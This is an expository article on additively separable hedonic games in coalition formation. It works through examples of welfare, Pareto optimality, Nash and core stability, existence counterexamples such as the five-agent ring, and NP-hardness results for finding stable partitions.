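# Coalition formation with additively separable preferences: welfare, stability, online arrival and strategic reporting

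## What is an additively separable hedonic game, and when is a partition good?

In game theory, coalition formation is the study of how individuals split into groups. These individuals, called agents, may be people, political parties or pieces of software. A hedonic game models coalition formation when each agent cares only about who is in her own group. Researchers have used hedonic games to model research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and wireless devices that share out tasks, among other settings (Aziz and Savani, 2016, *Hedonic games*).

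In an additively separable hedonic game, each agent attaches a number to every other agent, and a group is worth to her the sum of the numbers of its other members. Suppose a manager has to sort three employees into teams. Ines values Jonas at 4 and Mara at −1. Jonas values Ines at 1 and Mara at 2. Mara values Jonas at 2 and Ines at −3. An employee who works alone gets 0. There are five ways to divide three people:

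| Teams | Ines | Jonas | Mara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three together | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Ines and Jonas; Mara alone | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Jonas and Mara; Ines alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ines and Mara; Jonas alone | −1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| everyone alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two divisions tie for the highest total, but in each of them someone would rather move. If all three work together, Mara would rather work alone. If Ines and Jonas work together and Mara works alone, Jonas would rather work with Mara, who would be glad to have him. If the manager pairs Jonas with Mara, the total falls to 4, but neither of them wants to leave. Ines would like to join them, but Mara would object.

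### The model

A game has a finite set of n agents. A coalition is any non-empty group of them, and a partition puts every agent into exactly one coalition. Write u_i(j) for the value that agent i assigns to agent j. Her utility for a coalition C that contains her is then

u_i(C) = Σ u_i(j), summed over all members j of C other than i.

An agent alone in its coalition has utility 0 because the sum is empty, so any agent with negative utility would be better off alone.

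The game can be drawn as a graph in which each agent is a point and the arrow from i to j has weight u_i(j). A partition cuts the arrows between different coalitions, and an agent's utility is the total weight of her outgoing arrows that stay inside her coalition. If every two agents value each other equally, the game is symmetric, and each pair of arrows can be merged into one edge to give an undirected weighted graph. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, call preferences strict when no agent assigns the value 0 to another, and a game with such preferences is strict.

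The model is attractive because agents can describe their preferences concisely. In an unrestricted hedonic game, each agent ranks all 2^(n−1) coalitions she could belong to, which is 524,288 coalitions when there are 20 agents. In an additively separable game of the same size, each agent gives only 19 numbers, one for each other agent.

Additive separability limits the preferences the model can represent, because j must add the same amount to i's utility whoever else is present. This rules out synergies among three or more people. For example, a cellist who wants to play quartets may have no use for one or two other players but great use for three. If each player is worth 0 to her, the sum for all three is still 0. The model also excludes diminishing returns, since a team's fifth accountant counts for as much as its first. The running example in Aziz and Savani's chapter falls outside the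 model for a similar reason. Each of its three agents prefers being with either of the others to being alone, but prefers being alone to being in a group of three. Each agent would therefore have to assign positive values to both others, yet those values would have to add up to a negative number, which is impossible.

The model grew out of the theory in von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where a coalition earns an amount that its members can divide as they like, and the main question is who gets how much. In *Hedonic Coalitions*, Drèze and Greenberg (1980) gave each player a utility that depends on what she consumes and which coalition she belongs to. In hedonic games as now defined, utility depends only on the coalition. The idea received little attention for about twenty years, until Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) introduced additively separable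 games and their symmetric case in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*. In *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Pagano and Schlenga (2026) credit Robert Axelrod and colleagues with independently developing the essentials of the model in political science.

### Welfare and efficiency

The social welfare of a partition is the sum of all agents' utilities, shown in the last column of the table above. In a symmetric game it equals twice the total weight of the edges inside coalitions, because each such edge counts once for each of the two agents it connects.

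Finding the best partition can take a lot of computation, so much of the theory studies how close practical methods come to it. A method's approximation ratio is the smallest fraction of the maximum welfare that it obtains on any game. A method with ratio 1 always finds a best partition, and one with ratio 1/2 always obtains at least half the maximum. Many papers, including Pagano and Schlenga's, report the inverse, so a guarantee of 2 in those papers is a ratio of 1/2 here. When agents arrive one at a time and the method must place each one without information about later arrivals, this fraction is called the competitive ratio.

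If only welfare matters, every game can be treated as symmetric. Pagano and Schlenga note that replacing both u_i(j) and u_j(i) by their average, for any two agents i and j, leaves welfare unchanged, because the two values always enter the total together or not at all. But averaging does change what the agents want to do. In the example, the averaged values are 2.5 for Ines and Jonas, 2 for Jonas and Mara, and −2 for Ines and Mara. All five partitions keep the same total welfare, but Jonas no longer has a reason to leave Ines for Mara.

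Adding up utilities also assumes that a 4 from Ines means as much as a 4 from Mara. An agent who uses larger numbers gets more weight in the sum, and Pagano and Schlenga criticize the sum for this. They use the geometric mean of the utilities, known as Nash welfare, which ranks partitions the same way even if an agent multiplies all her numbers by ten. Most work on additively separable games has used the sum.

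Pareto optimality does not require comparing one agent's utility with another's. One partition Pareto-dominates another if it makes some agent better off and none worse off, and a partition is Pareto-optimal if no other partition dominates it. A partition of maximum welfare is always Pareto-optimal, since any partition that dominated it would have a higher sum of utilities. Pareto optimality is a more lenient standard, however, and a Pareto-optimal partition need not maximize welfare. In the example, three of the five partitions are Pareto-optimal, including the one that pairs Jonas and Mara, whose total welfare is below the maximum.

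### Stability against single agents

Stability concerns what agents would do if the manager let them move. A move is profitable if one agent becomes strictly better off by leaving her coalition for another existing one, or for a coalition of her own, while everyone else stays put. The four standard notions of stability against such moves differ in who can veto them. An agent with a veto uses it only if the move would make her worse off, not if she is indifferent.

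| | Members of the coalition she leaves have no veto | Members of the coalition she leaves have a veto |
|---|---|---|
| **Members of the coalition she joins have no veto** | Nash stability | contractual Nash stability |
| **Members of the coalition she joins have a veto** | individual stability | contractual individual stability |

A partition is stable in a given sense if no agent can make a profitable move without being vetoed. The theory has included such consent requirements from the beginning. Bullinger (2022), in *Computing Desirable Outcomes in Coalition Formation*, recounts that Drèze and Greenberg motivated them with James Meade's example from labour markets, in which a partner can enter or leave a firm only if all the other partners agree. Bullinger also examines letting a majority of the affected members decide, which seems closer to how a large club or an orchestra works than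 letting any one member block a move.

Each veto rules out some moves, so more partitions count as stable. Nash stability therefore implies individual stability and contractual Nash stability, and either of these implies contractual individual stability. Individual stability and contractual Nash stability do not imply each other, as the three employees show. When Ines and Jonas form a team, Jonas wants to join Mara. Mara welcomes him, so the partition is not individually stable, but it is contractually Nash stable because Ines would lose 4 and vetoes his leaving. When Jonas and Mara form a team, Ines wants to join them. She is alone, so nobody can veto her leaving and the partition is not contractually Nash stable, but it is individually stable because Mara vetoes her joining. Without vetoes, the three would never settle, because Jonas leaves Ines for Mara, Ines follows him, and Mara then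 leaves, so Ines and Jonas are again a team of two.

A partition is individually rational if no agent would be better off alone. Nash stability and individual stability both guarantee this, because an agent who leaves to be alone joins nobody who could refuse her. The guarantee fails if the members left behind can veto her departure. With all three employees together, Mara has a utility of −1 and wants to leave, but Jonas would lose 2 if she did, so the partition is contractually Nash stable even though it is not individually rational. *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (2019) makes the same observation about contractual individual stability. The contractual notions suit settings with binding commitments, but they are hard to defend as descriptions of what will last where people are free to resign.

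### Stability against groups

Several agents may also leave together. A coalition blocks a partition if every member would be strictly better off in it than in her current coalition, and the core is the set of partitions that no coalition blocks. A coalition weakly blocks a partition if no member would be worse off and at least one would be strictly better off. The strict core, which some authors call the strong core, is the set of partitions that no coalition weakly blocks, which is a more demanding condition. Under both definitions, a coalition can block a partition however much agents outside the coalition would lose.

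The strict core is contained in the core, since every blocking coalition is also weakly blocking. Partitions in the strict core are also individually stable, because if an agent could gain by joining a coalition without making any of its members worse off, she and those members would form a weakly blocking coalition.

Every partition in the strict core is Pareto-optimal, as Bullinger and Romen (2023) explain in *Stability in Online Coalition Formation*. If a new partition Pareto-dominates the old one, some agent is strictly better off in it. No member of her new coalition is worse off, so that coalition weakly blocks the old partition, which therefore cannot be in the strict core. Pareto optimality in turn implies contractual individual stability. If an agent gains by moving and nobody in the coalition she leaves or the one she joins is harmed, the move is a Pareto improvement, because it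 doesn't affect anyone else.

Suksompong (2018) notes in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* that neither Nash stability nor membership in the core implies the other. A symmetric game with the partition {p, q}, {r, s} shows that a Nash stable partition can lie outside the core. The mutual values are 2 for p and q and for r and s, 3 for p and r, −5 for p and s and for q and r, and 0 for q and s. If p joins r and s, she gets 3 − 5 = −2 instead of 2, and r gets the same by joining p and q. Neither q nor s can gain by moving, so the partition is Nash stable. But p and r would get 3 each by leaving together, so it is not in the core. Conversely, the four-agent game below has a partition in the core from which a single agent can gain by moving.

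### Friends and enemies

Three classes of game reduce the numbers to a distinction between friends and enemies.

- In friends-and-enemies games a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −1, so the two cancel.
- In appreciation-of-friends games a friend is worth n and an enemy −1.
- In aversion-to-enemies games a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n.

*Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues, 2004) introduced the ideas behind the two lopsided classes, appreciation of friends and aversion to enemies. Under appreciation of friends, a friend is worth n and an enemy −1, where n is the number of agents. An agent has only n − 1 others to consider, so one friend outweighs any possible number of enemies, and the agent compares coalitions by their number of friends, using enemies only to break ties. Under aversion to enemies, a friend is worth 1 and an enemy −n, so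 the agent compares enemies first and uses friends to break ties. With five agents, a coalition with one friend and three enemies is worth −2 in a friends-and-enemies game, 2 under appreciation of friends and −14 under aversion to enemies.

All three classes are strict because they don't permit the value 0. They need not be symmetric, since i may count j as a friend while j counts i as an enemy. Bullinger and Romen also consider a variant of friends-and-enemies games that is not strict, because an agent may be neutral towards another and assign it the value 0.

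Under aversion to enemies, a single enemy pushes an agent's utility below 0, so nobody shares a coalition with an enemy in an individually rational partition. Mutual friendships form a graph, with an edge between two agents when each is the other's friend. Pagano and Schlenga point out that a partition is individually rational exactly when every coalition is a clique of this graph, meaning that every two members are joined by an edge. Two agents therefore cannot share a coalition in such a partition if only one considers the other a friend.

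### A four-agent example

Let a, b, c and d play a symmetric game with the values ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0. Everybody likes a. Agents c and d are indifferent to each other, and b gets on with neither. Four of the fifteen partitions are enough to separate most of the notions above:

| Partition | a | b | c | d | Welfare | Fraction of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,c,d}, {b} | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
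| {a,c}, {b}, {d} | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1/2 |
| {a,b}, {c}, {d} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/6 |
| {a,b,c,d} | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/6 |

The optimum is {a,c,d}, {b}. Its coalitions contain both edges of weight 3, and adding the only other positive edge, ab, would also add the two edges of −3. The partition is Nash stable. If b joined the others, she would get 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. If a moved to b, her utility would fall from 6 to 1, and c and d would lose by leaving a. The partition is also in the strict core. Agent a could do better only in the coalition of all four, where c and d would drop to 0, and no coalition without a gives c or d positive utility.

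The partition {a,b}, {c}, {d} has a sixth of that welfare, but it is Pareto-optimal. Agent b's utility is 1, and only {a,b} gives her that much, because the presence of c or d lowers her utility by 3. Any partition that does not hurt b must therefore keep her alone with a, which fixes a's utility at 1 and leaves c and d with nothing to gain from each other. The partition is also contractually Nash stable. Agent a would like to join c or d, but b would veto the move because her utility would fall from 1 to 0. No other agent has a profitable move. Agent c would get 3 − 3 = 0 by joining a and b, which is what she has now, and the same holds for d.

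The partition is stable only because b can veto a's move. It is not individually stable, because c would accept a. It is not in the core either, because a and c both gain by pairing up, a from 1 to 3 and c from 0 to 3.

The partition {a,c}, {b}, {d} is in the core, but one agent can gain by moving without making anyone worse off. For a to gain strictly, she would need a coalition with at least two others. If b is among them, b ends up below 0; if they are c and d, c stays at 3. The other agents gain nothing from one another, so no coalition blocks. But if d joins a and c, d rises from 0 to 3, a rises from 3 to 6, and c stays at 3. The partition is therefore neither contractually individually stable nor Pareto-optimal, and it is outside the strict core because {a,c,d} weakly blocks it.

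The welfare of {a,b}, {c}, {d} can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. If every 3 in the game is replaced by a larger number M, and every −3 by −M, the same arguments show that the partition is Pareto optimal and contractually Nash stable. Its welfare is still 2, while the optimum grows to 4M, so it achieves only 1/(2M) of the optimum. Pareto optimality and contractual Nash stability together therefore guarantee no fixed positive share of the optimum.

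## When does a stable partition exist?

Suppose that agent 1 likes agent 2 but 2 dislikes 1, with u_1(2) = 1 and u_2(1) = −1. Neither of the game's two partitions is Nash stable, because 1 gains by joining 2 when they are apart, and 2 gains by leaving when they are together. Bullinger, in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, calls this a run-and-chase situation. The game does have a stable partition if agents can veto others joining their coalition, or if they can veto others leaving it. The partition {1}, {2} is individually stable because 2 refuses to let 1 in, and {1, 2} is contractually Nash stable because 1 refuses to let 2 go.

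A stable partition can fail to exist only in games with both positive and negative values. If no value is negative, no agent can do better than in one coalition of all agents, and if no value is positive, no agent can do better than alone.

### Symmetric games have Nash-stable partitions

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric game has a Nash-stable partition. Write w(i,j) for the value that i and j assign to each other, and let W be the total weight of the edges inside coalitions, which is half the social welfare. Suppose agent i moves from coalition C to coalition D. The edges between i and the rest of C no longer count, the edges between i and D now do, and no other edge is affected. So

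change in W = Σ w(i,j) over all j in D − Σ w(i,j) over all other members j of C.

The first sum is i's utility after the move and the second is her utility before it, so W rises by exactly her gain. Nobody therefore has a profitable move in a partition that maximizes W, and such a partition exists because there are finitely many partitions. Game theorists call a quantity that rises with every profitable move a potential.

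In the four-agent example, the partition {a,b}, {c}, {d} has W = 1. Agent a gains 2 by joining c, which raises W to 3. Agent d then gains 3 by joining them, which raises W to 6. The resulting partition, {a,c,d}, {b}, is optimal, and no agent wants to move.

Nash stability implies the three notions with vetoes, so symmetric games have partitions that are stable in all four senses. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, extend the argument to rules under which coalitions vote on who may enter or leave. These rules only forbid some profitable moves, and the rest still raise W. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues study the same four notions with limits on coalition size in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*. Symmetric games still have stable partitions under such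 limits, because a partition with the largest W among those that respect the limits admits no profitable move to another of them.

Without symmetry, a move also changes the utilities of other agents by amounts unrelated to the mover's gain. The full change in welfare is

the mover's gain + Σ u_j(i) over all j in D − Σ u_j(i) over all other members j of C.

In a symmetric game, the last two terms also add up to the gain. In the two-agent game at the start of this section, they cancel the gain. When agent 1 joins agent 2, one agent gains 1 and the other loses 1, so welfare is 0 in both partitions and does not determine where the agents stop moving.

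The potential also does not rule out deviations by groups. When two agents leave their partners for each other, the edge between them counts toward both their utilities but only once toward W, and W also loses the edges to their former partners. The game on p, q, r and s in the previous section is an example. The partition {p,q}, {r,s} has W = 4, the maximum. If p and r pair up, each gains 1, but W falls to 3 because one edge of weight 3 replaces two edges of weight 2. The partition that maximizes welfare is therefore outside the core, although the core does contain {p,r}, {q}, {s}.

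### Five agents in a ring

*A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) presents a game, used earlier by Bogomolnaia and Jackson, that has no individually stable partition. Five agents sit in a ring. Each values the agent before her at 2, the agent after her at 1, and the other two at −4. Agent 1, for example, values agent 5 at 2 and agent 2 at 1.

No partition of the five agents in the ring is individually stable. Any three of them include two who are not neighbours, so a coalition of three or more contains someone with utility at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, who would leave to be alone. Two agents who are not neighbours would also separate. That leaves only single agents and pairs of neighbours, and because five is odd, at least one agent, i, is alone. The next agent in the ring is either alone or with her own successor, so her utility is at most 1. She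 would get 2 by joining i, and i would accept her because i's utility would rise from 0 to 1.

The argument also shows that the core is empty. An agent with negative utility blocks a partition by herself, and in the remaining partitions i and her successor both gain by forming a pair. More generally, Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, find that such a ring has an empty core whenever agents prefer a pair with either friend to any group in which they have at least as many enemies as friends.

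In this game, i assigns j a positive value exactly when j assigns i a positive value. Mutual likes and dislikes therefore do not guarantee that a Nash stable or even an individually stable partition exists. The potential argument also requires i and j to assign each other the same value.

A contractually Nash-stable partition does exist, with all five agents together. Each agent has utility 2 + 1 − 8 = −5 and wants to leave, but her neighbours like her and veto her departure.

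### Four agents, one of them popular

Sung and Dimitrov give a different counterexample for contractual Nash stability. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each value agent 4 at 1, and agent 4 values everyone at 0. In the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, each agent values the next at 0 and the previous one at −2.

Nobody assigns a positive value to 1, 2 or 3, so nobody vetoes their leaving. If two of them share a coalition, one of the two dislikes the other and has utility at most −2 + 1 = −1, so she leaves. In a stable partition the three must therefore be in separate coalitions, and 4 is either alone or with one of them. If 4 is alone, any of the three gains by joining 4. If 4 is with 1, agent 3 joins them, because she is indifferent to 1 and likes 4. Likewise, 1 joins if 4 is with 2, and 2 joins if 4 is with 3, so no partition is contractually Nash stable.

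If members of the receiving coalition can veto a newcomer, the partition {1}, {2}, {3,4} is stable in this game, because only agent 2 wants to move and agent 3 refuses to admit her. The game therefore has an individually stable partition, although it has no contractually Nash-stable one. The reverse holds for the ring of five, so the existence of one kind of stable partition does not guarantee the existence of the other.

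The difficulty comes from agents who like someone but whom nobody likes. Sung and Dimitrov prove that a contractually Nash-stable partition exists if every agent who likes someone is also liked by someone. One such partition puts all agents whom somebody likes into one coalition and leaves every other agent alone. Each member of the large coalition is liked by some agent. That agent likes someone, so by assumption somebody likes her too. She therefore belongs to the same coalition and vetoes that member's departure. The agents left alone like nobody, so they have no reason to move.

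### A symmetric game with an empty core

Symmetry rules out both of the previous examples, but it does not guarantee a core partition. Aziz and colleagues give a symmetric game with six agents and these values:

- 6 for the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6
- 5 for the pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 1
- 4 for the pairs 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 1
- −33 for every other pair

No agent's positive values add up to more than 19, so anyone who shares a coalition with an agent she values at −33 would rather be alone. In a core partition, no coalition contains such a pair. This rules out coalitions of four or more and leaves four coalitions of three:

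| Coalition | Utilities |
|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 10 for agent 1, 11 for agent 2, 9 for agent 3 |
| {3,4,5} | 10 for agent 3, 11 for agent 4, 9 for agent 5 |
| {5,6,1} | 10 for agent 5, 11 for agent 6, 9 for agent 1 |
| {1,3,5} | 8 for each |

Any two of these coalitions overlap, so a partition contains at most one of them. Suppose it contains {3,4,5}. Then agent 5 gets 9, agent 1 gets at most 6 and agent 6 gets at most 5. The coalition {5,6,1} blocks, because it would give 10 to agent 5, 9 to agent 1 and 11 to agent 6. Adding 2 to every agent's number, with 5 becoming 1 and 6 becoming 2, leaves the game unchanged, so the same reasoning rules out {1,2,3} and {5,6,1}. If the partition contains none of the three coalitions, agents 1, 3 and 5 get at most 8 each and the others at most 6, so {1,2,3} blocks.

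Starting from {1,2}, {3,4,5}, {6}, the blocking coalitions form a cycle. Agents 1, 5 and 6 break away, leaving {2} and {3,4}. Then 1, 2 and 3 break away, leaving {4} and {5,6}. Finally, 3, 4 and 5 break away, which restores the first partition. All three partitions have W = 21, the maximum, so they are Nash stable.

### Pareto-optimal partitions always exist

Every hedonic game has a Pareto-optimal partition, even if preferences are only ordinal. Starting from any partition, we can repeatedly move to one that Pareto-dominates the current one. Each move makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so no partition can recur. Since there are finitely many partitions, the process must end, and it can only end at a Pareto-optimal one. The proof is shorter for additively separable games, because any partition of maximum welfare is Pareto-optimal.

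Pareto optimality implies contractual individual stability, so every game also has a contractually individually stable partition. Sung and Dimitrov prove a slightly stronger result that allows players to leave in groups. Every game has a partition from which no group can deviate in a way that makes at least one of its members better off and no player worse off. Any such deviation would be a Pareto improvement, so a Pareto-optimal partition has this property.

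If the process starts with everyone alone, no agent's utility ever falls below 0, so the final partition is also individually rational. This answers the objection that a contractual notion of stability may keep agents in coalitions they like less than being alone. But agents can still be kept from moving to a coalition they prefer, because other members can veto the move. In the ring of five, the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} is Pareto-optimal and individually rational. Agent 1 would rather be with agent 5, and agent 5 would rather have her, but agent 2 would lose 2 units of utility and can forbid the move.

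### Appreciation of friends: strongly connected components

Restricting the values to friends and enemies restores stronger guarantees against deviations by groups. In *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*, Dimitrov and co-authors prove that the strict core is never empty under appreciation of friends. None of the three classes of this kind guarantees Nash stability, however, because the two-agent game at the start fits each of them once its numbers are adjusted.

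The construction uses a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i counts j as a friend. A strongly connected component is a set of agents who can all reach one another by following arrows, and which cannot be enlarged without losing this property. An agent on no closed loop of arrows is a component by herself. Each agent belongs to exactly one component, so the components form a partition.

To see that this partition is in the strict core, suppose that a coalition S weakly blocks it.

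1. Look only at the arrows between members of S, and split S into the strongly connected components of this smaller graph. At least one of them, T, has no arrows to the rest of S. Otherwise one could keep following arrows from component to component and would eventually return to an earlier one, and the components on that loop would have been a single component.
2. All members of T can reach one another, so T lies inside one component C of the original graph. Every friend that a member of T has in S is in T, and therefore in C.
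3. No member of T may be worse off in S than in C, and agents compare numbers of friends first. She must therefore have as many friends in S as in C, which means that all her friends in C are already in T.
4. Hence no arrow leads from T to the rest of C. Since every member of C can reach every other, there is no rest, and T = C.
5. The members of C now have the same number of friends in S as in C, so they accept S only if it contains no additional enemies. Any additional member would be an enemy, so S = C. But then nobody gains, and S does not weakly block after all.

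The resulting coalitions can contain many enemies. Let 100 agents form a ring in which each counts only the next one as a friend. They form a single component, and each member has one friend and 98 enemies, for a utility of 100 − 98 = 2. No subgroup can do better, because any smaller coalition would leave some member without her only friend.

If a 101st agent considers one of them a friend but nobody considers her a friend, she stays outside because every member would lose 1 if she joined. She would gain 101 − 99 = 2 by joining, so the partition is not Nash stable. It is individually stable, as is every partition in the strict core.

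### Aversion to enemies: repeated largest cliques

Under aversion to enemies, Dimitrov and co-authors construct a partition in the core. They make a largest clique in the graph of mutual friendships a coalition, remove its members, and repeat with the remaining agents until none are left. The coalitions, in order of removal, are C_1, C_2 and so on.

Every agent has only friends in her coalition, so her utility is the size of the coalition minus 1. Suppose S blocks the partition. Its members must all have positive utility in S, so none of them has an enemy there, and S is a clique. Let C_k be the earliest coalition that contains members of S, and let i be one of those members. All of S was still available when the procedure chose C_k, and C_k was a largest clique at that point, so S is no larger than C_k. Agent i therefore does not gain from joining S, which contradicts S blocking the partition.

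The partition is also individually stable. If i wanted to leave C_j for C_k and all members of C_k accepted her, C_k with i added would be a clique. It would be larger than C_k because it includes i, and larger than C_j because i gains by moving. All its members were still available when the procedure removed the first of C_j and C_k, so the procedure would have chosen a smaller clique over a larger one, which is impossible.

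However, the strict core can be empty. Suppose 1 and 2 are mutual friends, 2 and 3 are mutual friends, and 1 and 3 are mutual enemies. Enemies cannot stay together, so 2 can be with at most one of the others. If 2 is with 1, the coalition {2,3} weakly blocks, because 3 gains and 2 is indifferent. Likewise, if 2 is with 3, {1,2} weakly blocks. If all three are alone, both coalitions weakly block.

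In *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012), appreciation of friends is a case of top responsiveness, which means that an agent judges a coalition first by the best group for her within it. Aversion to enemies is a case of bottom responsiveness, which means that she judges it first by the worst group for her within it. Both properties guarantee stable partitions, even when preferences are not additively separable.

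### Single agents in games of friends and enemies

Neither construction applies to friends-and-enemies games. *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe, 2023) covers all three classes with two conditions on the values. An individually stable partition exists if the game has at most one distinct nonnegative value. A contractually Nash-stable partition exists if it has at most one distinct nonpositive value. Games with one value for friends and one for enemies meet both conditions.

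Their proof follows sequences of moves and bounds the total effect on the agents who do not move. The same method yields a corrected potential. Let x be the only nonnegative value, and let P be the number of pairs of agents who share a coalition. Suppose agent i leaves a coalition with c other agents and joins one with d agents, all of whom accept her.

- Each of the d agents values her at x, since x is the only value at which they would not refuse her. Together they gain x·d.
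- Each of the c agents values her at x or less. Together they lose at most x·c.
- Welfare therefore rises by at least i's gain plus x·(d − c), while P changes by d − c.

Welfare minus x·P therefore rises by at least i's gain whenever i moves to a coalition that accepts her, so a partition that maximizes this quantity is individually stable. For contractual Nash stability, suppose that −y is the only value that is 0 or less. The agents whom i leaves must then all value her at −y, and the same calculation shows that welfare plus y·P rises.

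Both earlier counterexamples have one value too many. The ring of five uses two positive values, 2 and 1, and the game with the popular agent uses two nonpositive values, 0 and −2.

Brandt and colleagues also show how much depends on letting a single member veto a move. In an aversion-to-enemies game with four agents, 1 counts 2 as an enemy, 3 counts 4 as an enemy, and all other opinions are friendly. The receiving coalition decides by majority, and a tie counts as consent. Agents 1 and 3 would each leave a coalition containing their enemy. If 1 is with 3 or with 4, agent 2 gains by joining them, and the move is allowed because only 1 objects and the vote is tied. So 1 must be alone, and by the same reasoning 3 must be alone, but then they gain by pairing up, so no partition is stable.

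Friends-and-enemies games may also have no stable partition when moves require a majority vote, though such games are hard to find. The smallest that Brandt and colleagues could construct have 23 agents when the coalition being left votes and 183 when the coalition being joined votes. If the members of both coalitions vote together, a stable partition exists in every game with only two values.

The strict core of a friends-and-enemies game can also be empty. One example is a ring of five agents in which neighbors are mutual friends (value 1) and all other pairs are mutual enemies (value −1).

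- In a coalition of four, in three agents who are not consecutive, or in two who are not neighbours, someone has negative utility and leaves.
- If all five are together, everyone has 0, and any two neighbours would rather be a pair.
- If three consecutive agents are together, the last of them has 0. She would get 1 with the next agent in the ring, who has at most 1 now and loses nothing.
- In every other partition someone is alone, and she and a neighbour weakly block it in the same way.

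The arguments above do not settle whether the core itself can be empty in this class, so the table has a question mark there. The results in the first column also hold for strict games. The ring with values 2, 1 and −4 contains no 0, and the game with the popular agent still has no contractually Nash-stable partition if every 0 becomes −0.1. The table covers only existence, not how hard it is to find a stable partition or to maintain one as agents arrive.

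| Does every game have such a partition? | All games | Symmetric | Appreciation of friends | Aversion to enemies | Friends and enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Individually stable | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contractually Nash stable | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contractually individually stable | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In the core | no | no | yes | yes | ? |
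| In the strict core | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Pareto-optimal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

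## How hard is it to find a stable partition, and do agents reach one by moving?

A manager who wants a stable partition may face any of three tasks: checking whether a proposed partition is stable, deciding whether the game has a stable partition, or finding one in a game that is guaranteed to have one. Trying every partition works only in small games, since even 20 agents can be partitioned in more than 51 trillion ways. Computer scientists call a task easy if some algorithm completes it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

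### Checking a proposed partition

Stability against moves by single agents is easy to check. Each of the n agents can move to at most n coalitions, including a new one of her own, so there are at most n² moves to examine. For each move, adding up a few values shows whether the agent gains and whether anyone with a veto loses.

The core is harder to check because any group may break away, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, hide an arithmetic puzzle in a symmetric game. In a small instance, the puzzle asks whether some of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 7, half of their total. One agent stands for each number, and there are four others, x, x′, y and y′, with these values:

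- 21 for x and x′, 7 for y and y′, and 14.1 for x and y
- a + 0.1 for x and the agent who stands for the number a
- −a for y and the agent who stands for the number a
- 0 for every other pair

The proposed partition pairs x with x′ and y with y′, and leaves the number agents alone. Neither x′ nor y′ can do better. Agent x can get more than 21 only in a coalition with y and number agents whose numbers add up to at least 7. Agent y would then get 14.1 minus that sum, which is more than her current 7 only if the sum is at most 7. A blocking coalition therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here x, y and the agents for 3 and 4 can break away, which gives x 21.3, y 7.1 and the other two 0.1 each.

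This puzzle is NP-hard when it has many large numbers. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is NP-complete if its solutions are also easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Checking whether a partition is in the core is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" answer has easily checked evidence. Here that evidence is a blocking coalition. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a partition is Pareto optimal is also coNP-complete, even when the partition puts all agents together.

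### Deciding whether a stable partition exists

Sung and Dimitrov (2010), in *Computational complexity in additive hedonic games*, proved that deciding whether a game has a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete, as is deciding whether it has an individually stable one. They also proved that the question is NP-hard for the core and the strict core. All four results hold even if the values are small numbers. Bullinger later settled the remaining case by proving that the problem is also NP-complete for contractual Nash stability. A contractually individually stable partition always exists.

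The problem remains hard even when preferences use only a few distinct values. Sung and Dimitrov's hardness proof for Nash stability uses four positive values and one negative value. Brandt and colleagues need only one of each, provided that the negative value is at least as large in absolute value as the positive one, so their result covers friends-and-enemies games and aversion-to-enemies games.

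Many of these proofs use a game without a stable partition as a building block. For the core, Aziz and colleagues use the six-agent symmetric game from the previous section. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding, given a set of elements and a list of triples, whether triples can be chosen from the list so that each element is in exactly one of them.

1. Each element gets its own copy of the six-agent game, which has an empty core as long as all six agents stay among themselves. The most that agent 6 can get there is 11.
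2. Each triple gets one extra agent. She and the three agents numbered 6 from the copies for her elements value each other at 10.25, and those three value one another at 0.5.
3. If all three join her, each gets 10.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11.25, which is enough to keep them. If only two join, each gets 10.75 and can still be lured back by an offer of 11.
4. Once agent 6 has left a copy for good, the other five can settle as {1,2} and {3,4,5}.

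The whole game therefore has a core partition if and only if some of the triples together cover every element exactly once, so deciding whether the core is empty remains NP-hard in symmetric games.

Peters and Elkind give general conditions under which such constructions work. Agents must be free to rank coalitions of two as they like, and a few enemies must be enough to spoil a coalition. For Nash and individual stability, it suffices that agents prefer being alone to being with an enemy and at most one friend, or with two friends and five or more enemies. Deciding whether a stable partition exists is then NP-complete, even if all friendships are mutual and nobody has more than three friends.

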